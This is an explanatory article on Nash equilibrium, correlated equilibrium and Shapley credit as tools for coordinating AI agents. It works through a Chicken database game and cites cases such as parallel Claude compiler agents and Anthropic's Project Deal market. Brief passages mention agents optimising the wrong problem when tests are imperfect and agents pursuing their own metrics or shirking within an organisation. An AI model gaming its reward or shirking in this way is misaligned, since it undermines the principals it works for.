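# Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and Shapley credit as tools for coordinating AI agents

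## Games, payoffs and teams of agents

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on the others' choices as well as its own. *Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that none of the participants may have intended the result. A traffic jam is an example. Mathematicians and economists developed the theory mostly with people and firms in mind, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that act on someone's behalf and encounter other such systems. Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and the Shapley value recur in that work. Both kinds of equilibrium describe joint behaviour in which no participant would gain by changing only its own part. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a shared result according to what each participant added to it.

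### Two cases

In one experiment, sixteen copies of one AI model wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described the experiment in early 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. No copy was in charge. To avoid duplicating work, each copy claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder, and the version-control software rejected any second claim.

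This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Then the copies moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which is one giant task. Although all sixteen copies were working for one company towards the same result, each hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so running sixteen was no better than running one. Carlini got the work moving again by having an established compiler build a large, random part of the kernel on each run, which left each copy with a different remainder and different bugs to fix.

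In the second case, the agents have several owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company gave each of 69 employees an AI agent and let the agents trade the employees' belongings with one another. The employees could not step in once trading had begun. One agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike at around $75, another countered with $55, and they settled on $65. In the run that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

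Companies have started to try the same thing with larger sums. According to TASS's *AI agents of Russia, India made cross-border deal on Sber platform*, an agent for the Russian fertiliser producer PhosAgro bought 100 metric tons of a chemical reagent, worth about $323,000, from an Indian supplier that also had an agent. Agents on the platform negotiate price, volume and delivery terms. The account comes from the press service of the bank that runs the platform, so although it is decent evidence of commercial interest, it doesn't reliably show how well the agents bargain.

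Agents with different owners may also share a resource without negotiating over it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss GovSim, a test in which groups of language models fish from one lake, graze one pasture or pollute one environment. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure may not apply to current ones, but the structure of the problem has not changed.

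### What the agents are

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it receives. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as web search or a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents in much the same way, as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

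In that research system, a lead agent splits up a question and hands the parts to subagents, but coordination problems can still arise. When the lead agent in early versions gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective and clear task boundaries.

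### Reading a payoff table

Game theorists describe cases like these in terms of players, actions and payoffs. The *players* are whoever makes choices, here the agents. Each player has a set of *actions*, and a *joint action* is a list with one action for every player. Each player also has a *payoff* for every joint action, a number that measures how much that player values the outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that the outcome itself may be money, winning or a feeling of guilt, and that game theorists consider only how the players evaluate it.

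The whole game fits in a table when two players choose at the same time from short lists. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) call such games matrix games in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*. Suppose agents A and B belong to different companies and use the same web service, which slows down for both when they overload it. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B: light use | B: heavy use |
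|---|---|---|
| **A: light use** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: heavy use** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A chooses the row, B chooses the column, and the cell where they meet lists A's payoff first and B's second. If A uses the service heavily while B holds back, A gets 4 and B gets 0.

A *best response* is an action that gives a player its highest payoff against a particular choice by the others. Heavy use is A's best response whether B chooses light use (A gets 4 instead of 3) or heavy use (A gets 1 instead of 0). Light use is therefore a *dominated action*, meaning that it does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. An action that sometimes ties with the alternative and otherwise does worse is only weakly dominated. The same reasoning holds for B, so two agents that each maximize their own payoff end up in the bottom right cell with 1 each.

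Both would prefer the top left cell. A change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and going from 1, 1 to 3, 3 is one. The outcomes that allow no Pareto improvement form the *Pareto frontier*. These outcomes aren't necessarily fair. In this table they include 3, 3 but also the two lopsided cells, because any change from 4, 0, for example, would make A worse off.

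Pareto comparisons are convenient because they don't require comparing one player's payoffs with another's. A's 3 and B's 3 need not represent equal satisfaction. Doubling all of B's payoffs would not change the preferences they represent or any player's best response. But adding the payoffs in a cell, so that 3, 3 is worth "6 in total", assumes a common unit, which two companies with different aims may not have.

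Players can also randomise. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and the player values the result by its expected payoff, the average payoff weighted by probability. If B flips a fair coin to choose between light and heavy use, A expects ½·4 + ½·1 = 2.5 from heavy use and ½·3 + ½·0 = 1.5 from light use. In general, if each player *j* independently takes action aⱼ with probability σⱼ(aⱼ), the joint action has probability σ₁(a₁)·σ₂(a₂)·…·σₙ(aₙ). Player *i*'s expected payoff is the sum, over all joint actions, of that probability times *i*'s payoff.

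When agents choose independently, the probability of each joint outcome is the product of their separate probabilities, which limits how well they can coordinate. If two copies of Claude each flip their own coin to choose between two bugs, they pick the same bug half the time. They can rule out collisions only if each is certain to pick a different bug, and identical copies have no obvious way to work out which should take which. Carlini's task files avoided this problem because both copies could see them, so one copy's choice could depend on the other's.

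### How far interests conflict

Hammond and colleagues classify interactions between AI agents by whether the agents' objectives are the same, overlap, or are completely opposed. The outcomes a designer can hope for depend heavily on which of these applies.

In a *common-payoff game*, every player receives the same payoff from every outcome. The compiler team is the natural example, and Hammond and colleagues think such games perhaps arise most often in practice when a single owner deploys several agents on one task. They warn against confusing identical objectives with symmetric ones, such as those of two agents that each want a prize only one can win. When the payoff is truly common, a best joint action is one that gives the highest payoff, and the team can fall short only by not finding it or not coordinating on it.

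In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two-player chess and poker are zero-sum, and so is haggling over a price once both sides are certain to trade. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can pick a strategy that guarantees it a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore build a strong chess program without knowing which opponents it will face. This approach doesn't generally work in common-payoff and mixed-motive games, because an agent that is excellent with one partner may be useless with another.

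Most real cases are *mixed-motive games*, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The bike sale as a whole belongs here. Any price between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay leaves both better off than no deal, and within that range every dollar moves from one to the other. The web-service table belongs here too, as the harsher variety called a *social dilemma*: each agent gains by defecting, here by heavy use, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write a mixed motive as a weighted average,

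uᵢ(a) = αᵢ·vᵢ(a) + (1 − αᵢ)·V(a),

where *a* is the joint action, vᵢ is agent *i*'s private payoff, V is a payoff for the whole team, and αᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of self-interest. If every αᵢ is 0, the game is a common-payoff game. The formula is tidy, but it presupposes a V that means something to everyone. A company can write one down for its own agents. Two companies haggling over a reagent have no obvious V at all.

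Having a single owner also does not ensure that the αs are zero. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents inside one organisation often have their own tasks and measures of success. An agent may then pursue its own metric at the organisation's expense, or shirk and rely on the others' work. Whether a team plays a common-payoff game therefore depends on what each member pursues.

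### Whose payoffs

The payoffs in these tables are the agents' own. An agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, may want something else.

In a harmless example from Project Deal, an agent working from an interview of less than ten minutes bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his tastes correctly but missed that he didn't need a second snowboard. Carlini encountered a more serious form of this problem. His agents worked towards whatever the automated tests rewarded, and he found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

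Principals do not always notice when their agents get them a worse deal. In two of the four parallel versions of its market, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model as their agent. The weaker model sold a folding bike for $38, while the stronger one sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Employees with weaker agents got worse prices across the market, but people rated both models' deals as equally fair, at about the scale's midpoint of 4.

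One way to give an agent aims is *reinforcement learning*. A program acts and receives a number, the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a *policy*, a rule that determines what the program does from what it observes. When several programs learn together, each adjusts its actions to maximise its own reward (Zemmari, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*). Because the others are changing too, actions that used to earn high reward may stop doing so. Herrmann and Abel (2025), in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim of the field as finding optimal policies for two or more agents. That aim is clear enough when the agents share one reward. When their rewards conflict, "optimal" needs a definition, and much of game theory is about providing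 one.

For a team trained in this way, the payoffs are known in the sense that the designer wrote the reward. They are less clear for a language-model agent. Developers use reinforcement learning on language models too, but the finished system contains no explicit record of how much the agent values a bike at $65, so any payoff table for it is a hypothesis about its behaviour. An experimenter can put a payoff table into the instructions and tell the model to score as many points as it can, but the model may not act accordingly. Its options also extend far beyond a two-by-two table because, as Hao and colleagues note, they include any text it could write.

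### Choosing separately and dividing together

Game theory has two branches, whose names mislead people. *Non-cooperative* theory studies which behaviour will hold when each player chooses for itself and nothing outside the game enforces promises. *Cooperative* theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, and studies what groups of them can achieve and how they should divide it. An encyclopedia article, *Game Theory*, also separates the branches by whether some mechanism makes agreements binding, so the distinction does not depend on how friendly the players are. The compiler team's copies shared one goal but chose separately, so the question of who would take which bug belongs to the non-cooperative branch. However, Hao and colleagues, like many computer scientists, use "cooperative" for any system whose agents share an objective.

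Whether cooperative or non-cooperative theory fits depends partly on infrastructure. On the Russian platform, digital signatures show on whose behalf each agent agrees to terms, and the payment system enforces the client's spending limits. These mechanisms bring agents closer to the binding agreements that cooperative theory assumes. Agents fishing from a shared lake with no authority over it have no similar mechanisms.

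For anyone who has to design or oversee a group of agents, the two branches between them address three questions.

A designer can ask sixteen agents to follow a plan, or ask two companies' agents to limit their use of a shared service. Such a plan is fragile if any one agent can raise its own payoff by departing from it. Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium are two ways to make this test exact.

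A game can have several stable outcomes. For example, everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of an older model, GPT-3.5, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and another to pull over to the left. The two failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Because the researchers created this conflict deliberately, the result shows how much damage incompatible conventions do but gives little evidence of how often they will occur. Drivers seldom mind which side they use, but the seller of a bike would rather get $65 and the buyer would rather pay $38, although both might accept either price.

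The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives each agent a single figure for its contribution to a team's result. When agents receive only a team score, training them requires working out which ones to reinforce. Companies that pool their agents' work would also need a way to split the proceeds. Assigning credit is difficult because an agent's contribution can depend on what the rest of the team has done. Carlini, for example, gave one of his agents the sole job of merging duplicate code that the others had written. That agent would have produced nothing alone, but it may have added a great deal to a team that already had a sprawling program. The Shapley value combines these varying contributions into one figure.

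## Nash and correlated equilibrium compared

Nash equilibrium tests whether a plan is stable when agents choose independently. Correlated equilibrium does the same when each agent first receives a signal that may be correlated with the others' signals. In some games, correlated signals give every agent a higher expected payoff than independent randomising would.

### One game to work with

The game of Chicken shows the difference. Suppose agents A and B belong to different companies, and each has a large job to run on the same database. Each agent can yield, by running its job slowly, or push, by running it at full speed. If both push, the database crashes and neither job finishes. The database scenario is invented, but the payoffs come from an example that Aumann (1987) used for the same purpose in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*.

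| | B: yield | B: push |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A: push** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A does better to push if B yields (7 instead of 6) and to yield if B pushes (2 instead of 0). Neither action is dominated, so each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Nash equilibrium

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, needed less than two pages to define an equilibrium and prove that one exists. In his terms, one list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. In today's notation, the strategies σ₁, …, σₙ form a *Nash equilibrium* if, for every player *i* and every action aᵢ′ that *i* could take,

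uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ).

σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except *i*, and uᵢ is *i*'s expected payoff. The condition means that no player can raise their expected payoff by switching to another action while the others keep their strategies. Checking single actions is enough because the payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so if no single action does better, no mixture does either.

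The players choose independently. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others".

Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In each, one agent pushes and the other yields. The agent that pushes would drop from 7 to 6 by yielding, and the agent that yields would drop from 2 to 0 by pushing. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either agent could go from 6 to 7 by pushing. Both pushing is not an equilibrium either, because either agent could go from 0 to 2 by yielding.

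The game also has a mixed equilibrium. Let *q* be the probability that B yields. A then expects 6q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 4q from yielding and 7q from pushing. A is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so q = 2/3. By symmetry, A also yields with probability 2/3. Each agent then expects 7 · 2/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. Both yield with probability 4/9, each one-sided outcome has probability 2/9, and the database crashes with probability 1/9.

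Strangely, A's payoffs determine B's probabilities. B gains nothing by randomising, since both of its actions have an expected payoff of 14/3, and it has to use the right probabilities only so that A will not want to deviate. This is not a very convincing explanation of why anyone would really act this way, and Aumann later offered a different interpretation of the probabilities.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof takes each list of strategies, one per player, and assigns to it the set of lists that counter it, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies in the original list. These sets are convex, so they contain every average of their members, and they vary without sudden gaps as the strategies change. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees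 that some list belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium. The proof does not show which equilibrium the players will reach. As Nash noted, all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, but this need not hold in other games. In Chicken, A prefers the equilibrium that gives it a payoff of 7, and B prefers the other one.

### A coin that both agents can see

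Suppose the agents agree to act on one coin flip. On heads, A pushes and B yields, and on tails they swap roles. Neither would break the agreement after seeing the result, because each result leads to a pure Nash equilibrium. The database never crashes, and each agent's expected payoff is ½ · 7 + ½ · 2 = 4.5.

This is fair, but it gives each agent slightly less than the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium. When the agents randomise independently, they sometimes crash the database, but they also both yield 4/9 of the time, which never happens with the coin. A better public signal would not help much. Once both agents have seen the signal, they must play some Nash equilibrium, because otherwise one of them would gain by deviating. The two payoffs add up to 9 in each pure equilibrium and to 28/3 in the mixed one, so no public lottery over the three can give both agents more than 14/3.

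### Private recommendations

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, allowed players to receive different but related signals. A *correlating device* produces these signals by drawing a joint action at random, with probabilities that all the players know, and sending each player only that player's part. The players can ignore the device.

A probability distribution *p* over joint actions is a *correlated equilibrium* if, for every player *i*, every action aᵢ that the device might recommend to *i*, and every alternative aᵢ′,

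Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. These are the *obedience inequalities*. The bracket is what *i* gains by obeying instead of switching, and the weights reflect how likely each combination is to accompany the recommendation aᵢ. In words, a player that has heard its own recommendation, and assumes that the others will follow theirs, never expects to gain by doing something else.

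To find the best device that treats A and B alike, let each one-sided outcome have probability *x* and a crash have probability *r*. Both agents then yield with probability 1 − 2*x* − *r*. Each agent has two obedience inequalities, one per recommendation.

An agent that hears "yield" loses 1 by obeying if the other also yields (6 instead of 7) and gains 2 if the other pushes (2 instead of 0). The inequality is −(1 − 2x − r) + 2x ≥ 0, which simplifies to 4x + r ≥ 1.

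An agent told to push gains 1 by obeying if the other yields and loses 2 if the other pushes, so a correlated equilibrium requires x − 2r ≥ 0.

Each agent's expected payoff is 6(1 − 2*x* − *r*) + 2*x* + 7*x* = 6 − 3*x* − 6*r*, so *x* and *r* should be as small as the inequalities allow. Allowing some crashes would let *x* fall by a quarter of the increase in *r*. Per unit of *r*, the lower *x* would raise the payoff by three quarters of a point, but the crashes would reduce it by six. The best choice is therefore *r* = 0 and *x* = 1/4. Both agents then yield half the time, each one-sided outcome happens a quarter of the time, and each agent expects 6 − 3/4 = 5.25.

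All four inequalities hold at these numbers:

- A hears "yield": ½ · (6 − 7) + ¼ · (2 − 0) = 0.
- A hears "push": ¼ · (7 − 6) + 0 · (0 − 2) = ¼.
- B hears "yield": ½ · (6 − 7) + ¼ · (2 − 0) = 0.
- B hears "push": ¼ · (7 − 6) + 0 · (0 − 2) = ¼.

The zeros mean that an agent that hears "yield" is indifferent between yielding and pushing. The probability that the other agent has also heard "yield" is ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3, so both actions have an expected payoff of 14/3, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The improvement comes from the remaining quarter of cases, in which the agent hears "push", knows that the other will yield, and gets 7.

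| Arrangement | Both yield | Only A yields | Only B yields | Crash | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Public coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Private device, equal thirds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Private device, best symmetric | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.25 |

Aumann's own device for this game was the one with equal thirds.

Private messages do better than the coin because they can get both agents to yield together. If a public announcement told both to yield, each would know that pushing was safe and would push to get the 7. With private messages, an agent told to yield doesn't know whether the other was told to yield or to push. If it pushes, it faces a one-in-three risk of a crash, which is just enough to deter it.

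The more tempting it is to push, the more often the device must use the one-sided outcomes. Forges and Ray (2024) give a general formula for Chicken, in which *a* is the crash payoff, *b* the payoff for yielding to a pusher, *c* the payoff when both yield, and *d* the payoff for pushing against a yielder. If *b* + *d* is less than 2*c*, the best symmetric device gives each one-sided outcome the probability (*d* − *c*) / [(*b* − *a*) + 2(*d* − *c*)]. With payoffs of 0, 2, 6 and 7, this is 1/4. As the temptation *d* − *c* shrinks towards zero, so does the share of one-sided outcomes.

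Another of Aumann's examples, with three players, shows even more clearly how ignorance can help. The first two players see a coin flip and use it to match their actions, one way on heads and another on tails. The third player, who doesn't see the coin, has three options. When the first two match, the middle option pays everyone 2. Each outer option pays the third player 3 after one result of the coin and nothing after the other, and pays the other two nothing either way. Without seeing the coin, the third player expects only 1.5 from an outer option and so takes the middle one. If the third player could see the coin, they would take the outer option that pays 3, and the others would get nothing. The arrangement gives everyone 2, while no Nash equilibrium gives any player more than 1.

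The signals don't have to name actions. In an example from the 1974 article that Forges and Ray describe, a device picks one of three outputs with equal probability. One player learns only whether it was the first, and the other learns only whether it was the third. In the database case, A could push if the output was the first, B could push if it was the third, and each could otherwise yield. This reproduces the device with equal thirds. Aumann showed in 1987 that private recommendations can reproduce the joint behaviour of any such scheme, so it is enough to study recommendations.

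### How the two sets of equilibria differ

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. If the device draws each player's action independently with the Nash equilibrium probabilities, a player learns nothing about the others' actions from its own recommendation. Following the recommendation is then a best response, because in a Nash equilibrium every action a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the others' strategies. But some correlated equilibria are not Nash equilibria. Under the device with a payoff of 5.25, each agent yields three quarters of the time, and both yield at once half the time. If the agents yielded independently at that rate, both would yield 9/16 of the time and they would crash the database 1/16 of the time.

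The sets also have different shapes. The obedience inequalities are linear in the probabilities, so if two distributions satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two. The correlated equilibria therefore form a *convex polytope*, a flat-sided solid without dents or holes. In Chicken, a distribution is four probabilities that add up to 1, and the polytope lies inside a tetrahedron whose corners are the four joint actions.

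The Nash equilibria of Chicken are three separate points, and averaging them need not give another equilibrium. In each pure equilibrium, one agent always yields and the other never does. Averaging the strategies from these two equilibria would have each agent yield independently half the time, but A would then expect 4 from yielding and 3.5 from pushing, so it would do better by always yielding.

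The convex shape makes it easier for designers to choose among correlated equilibria. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) describes a coordinator that picks a correlated equilibrium that minimises a system-wide objective, such as total delay. Because the objective and the inequalities are linear, this is a standard optimisation problem, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

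Correlation does not always expand what agents can achieve. In two-player zero-sum games, it cannot raise either player's payoff above the Nash level, because the other player would lose the same amount and could prevent that loss by playing its Nash strategy. Correlation also doesn't help in a social dilemma such as the earlier web-service game. An agent told "light use" gains by ignoring the message, whatever the other agent has been told, so heavy use by both remains the only correlated equilibrium.

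### Committing before the message arrives

A weaker condition applies if agents must decide whether to follow the device before they hear from it. A distribution *p* is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if, for every player *i* and every fixed action aᵢ′,

Σ p(a) · uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ p(a) · uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over all joint actions *a*. The left side is what *i* expects from following the device. The right side is what it expects from opting out in advance and playing aᵢ′ every time while the others still follow.

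In rock-paper-scissors, a distribution can satisfy the coarse condition but violate obedience. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, consider a device that tells both players to show the same sign, with each sign equally likely. If both obey, every round is a draw. A player that opts out and always plays paper faces each sign a third of the time and also breaks even on average, so the coarse condition holds. But a player told to play rock knows the other was told the same and can win by switching to paper, so obedience fails and the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

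In some games the weaker condition allows higher payoffs. Forges and Ray discuss a three-by-three game, due to Moulin and Vial, in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. A coarse device gives each player 4, while a player that opts out gets at most 8/3. The weaker condition adds no equilibria in Chicken, because each player has only two actions. Committing to "always push" changes a player's behaviour only when it would have been told to yield, so it gains the same amount by opting out as by disobeying that message.

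Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because adding up a player's obedience inequalities over all its possible recommendations gives the coarse condition. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg use the coarse condition to model agents that delegate play to an intermediary that cannot punish those who opt out. Like a mediator, such an intermediary acts for the agents, which a correlating device cannot do. The coarse condition also matters for agents that learn by repeated play, because some common learning rules lead to it.

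### Aumann's argument without a device

In 1987 Aumann argued that rational players produce a correlated equilibrium without anyone sending them messages. He was answering the complaint that the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium is consistent but circular, because a player has reason to play its part only if it expects the others to play theirs, and they have reason to do so only if they expect the same of it. *Bayesian* decision theorists would have each player assign probabilities to what the others will do, as it would for the weather, and then take the action with the highest expected payoff.

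Aumann's argument starts from a list of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything that anyone might be unsure about, including what each player does. Each player knows its own action and has some information that narrows down the possible states, though not always to one. Aumann then assumes that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that they would all assign the same probabilities to the states before receiving any information, and that every player is rational in the Bayesian sense in every state.

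A may know different things in different states where it pushes, but in each of them pushing is at least as good as yielding given what A knows. This remains true when we average over those states, weighted by the common prior. So pushing is at least as good as yielding given only that A pushes, which is the obedience inequality for "push". The same reasoning applies to A's yielding and to both of B's actions. Because the weights for both agents come from the same prior, one distribution satisfies all the inequalities and is a correlated equilibrium.

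In this account, each player knows what it will do, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about its action, not deliberate randomizing. Players' actions can be correlated even if the players have had no contact. Aumann gives the example of two people who went to the same business school. A third player who doesn't know what the school teaches will think the two are likely to act alike, but won't be able to guess how. Someone who faces two agents built on the same language model is in much the same position.

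Aumann's model relies heavily on the common prior, which he called the only element that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. He argues that different information can justify different probabilities, but that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different ones. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial, and Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, denies that rationality in Aumann's model makes correlated equilibrium unavoidable.

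Dropping the assumption gives only what Aumann calls a *subjective* correlated equilibrium, in which each player satisfies the inequalities using its own probabilities. This condition rules out very little. In a zero-sum game that Aumann gives as an example, each player expects to win 3 from the other. One believes that their actions will match two times in three, the other one time in three, and each does the best it can given its own beliefs. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, likewise start from common knowledge of rationality alone and arrive at a refined version of subjective correlated equilibrium, not the objective kind.

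In the database game, if A and B are each certain that the other will yield, both push and the database crashes every time, although each has chosen rationally given its beliefs. With a common prior, the probability of a crash is at most 1/5, because the inequality for "push" requires each one-sided outcome to be at least twice as likely as a crash.

A common prior seems a fair approximation for copies of one model with the same instructions. It is much harder to defend for agents from rival developers with different training data, and those agents are the most likely to have conflicting interests. A correlating device solves part of this problem, because if the sender publishes its odds and the agents believe them, they agree on the probabilities of the recommendations even if they disagree about other things.

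### What a correlating device needs

The agents have to trust the sender. Suppose A's company runs the device and always recommends that A push and B yield. A gets 7 every time. An honest device would also tell B to yield three times in four, so B has little reason to suspect any single message. Over many rounds, B could notice that it is never told to push. A sender could prove its honesty by publishing a sealed cryptographic record of each draw in advance and opening it after the agents have acted.

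The messages must stay private until then. Public messages, like the compiler team's task files, are fine when agents have no preference about who fixes which bug. In Chicken, they would stop the private device from working, because if both agents could see that both were told to yield, each would gain by pushing. Shared logs and conversation histories would have the same effect.

Each agent must also know how likely the other is to have received each instruction. An agent that hears "yield" should obey only if it thinks the probability that the other also heard "yield" is at most 2/3. An agent that mistakenly puts this probability at 80% will push.

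Finally, the designer has to know the agents' payoffs well enough to get the inequalities right. The device with an expected payoff of 5.25 is sensitive to small errors. If pushing against a yielder were really worth 7.1 to A instead of 7, A would expect 4.73 from disobeying "yield" and 4.67 from obeying. With equal thirds, an agent that hears "yield" expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from pushing, and obeying remains better until the 7 rises to 8. Giving up a quarter of a point for that margin seems reasonable. Im and colleagues build in such margins by requiring each inequality to hold with a chosen level of confidence. Raising that level leaves fewer distributions to choose from. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, relax the inequalities instead, arguing that neither people nor AI agents satisfy all of them exactly.

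People follow sound recommendations more often than unsound ones. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich that Forges and Ray review, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from a device that met the obedience inequalities and 53% from one that didn't. In a different game, Duffy, Lai and Lim found that more subjects coordinated when messages named an action than when they used a code. Anbarci and colleagues found that subjects became less willing to follow a device as its payoffs became more unequal, an effect the inequalities don't predict. We can infer little about software agents from these rates, but plain messages and fairly even payoffs seem sensible defaults for them too.

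For software agents, the simplest device is a small server that draws from a published table of probabilities and sends each agent its recommendation over an encrypted connection. The operator of a shared service, such as the database, could run one. Im and colleagues model an airport coordinator that recommends which aircraft to release for departure while each airline keeps the final decision. A random seed that two agents' developers agree on in advance requires less infrastructure, but if both agents can read the same draws, it is only a public coin because neither agent's recommendation is private.

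According to Forges and Ray, Bárány and Ben-Porath showed that, under suitable assumptions, players can reach any correlated equilibrium outcome without a sender by exchanging messages directly. *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* (Lehrer and Sorin, 1997) studies an intermediate arrangement, in which players send private messages to a mechanism that announces a public result, as in a vote with secret ballots. Each player can combine the announcement with its own private message, so even a public noticeboard could give two agents different information.

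## How agents compute or learn an equilibrium

Nash proved that an equilibrium exists, but his proof gives no practical way to reach one. A designer can compute an equilibrium in advance and announce it, or the agents can adjust their behaviour over many rounds. Both methods are easier for correlated equilibrium than for Nash equilibrium, though neither is sure to lead to a good equilibrium.

### Why a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute

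Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm. This label doesn't suit Nash equilibrium well, because it comes from the study of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou instead used a class called PPAD in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*.

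PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for a reason that a road map can illustrate. All the roads are one-way, and each junction has at most one road in and one road out. A driver starts at a junction with a road out but no road in. The driver can never return to a visited junction, because that junction would need an extra road in. Since the map is finite, the trip must end at another junction, one with no road out. But the number of junctions can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description, and nobody knows a shortcut that works on every such map.

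Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for games with four or more players. Every problem in the class PPAD can be rewritten as a search for a Nash equilibrium, so a fast method for finding equilibria would solve them all quickly. The result applies to finding very close approximations, because some games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which a computer cannot write out in full. Other researchers soon extended it to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) presents Chen and Deng's proof for two.

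Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium is impossible, but decades of work have not produced one. If some quick learning process always brought software agents to a Nash equilibrium, simulating it would provide such an algorithm, because the agents are themselves programs. Daskalakis and colleagues take their result as evidence that convergence takes prohibitively long in some games.

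The hardness result is about the worst case. Two-player zero-sum games have fast algorithms, and a laptop can solve any two-by-two game instantly. But a designer who puts many agents into a large mixed-motive game can't assume they will reach a Nash equilibrium.

### The linear program for Chicken

A *linear program* asks for the values of some unknowns that make a weighted sum as large as possible, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. Standard software solves these in polynomial time. In the database version of Chicken, the unknowns are the probabilities of the four joint actions. Let p(YP) be the probability that A yields and B pushes, and name the others in the same way. With total payoff as the objective, the program is to maximise

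12·p(YY) + 9·p(YP) + 9·p(PY) + 0·p(PP)

subject to

- A hears "yield": −p(YY) + 2·p(YP) ≥ 0
- A hears "push": p(PY) − 2·p(PP) ≥ 0
- B hears "yield": −p(YY) + 2·p(PY) ≥ 0
- B hears "push": p(YP) − 2·p(PP) ≥ 0
- the four probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative.

The private device from the previous section was the best one that treats the agents alike, and it also has the highest total payoff of all correlated equilibria. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the total payoff equals 9 + 3·p(YY) − 9·p(PP). Adding the two "yield" conditions shows that p(YY) is at most p(YP) + p(PY), so p(YY) can't exceed ½ and the total can't exceed 10.5. The total reaches 10.5 only when both agents yield half the time and each one-sided outcome happens a quarter of the time, which is the distribution the device uses.

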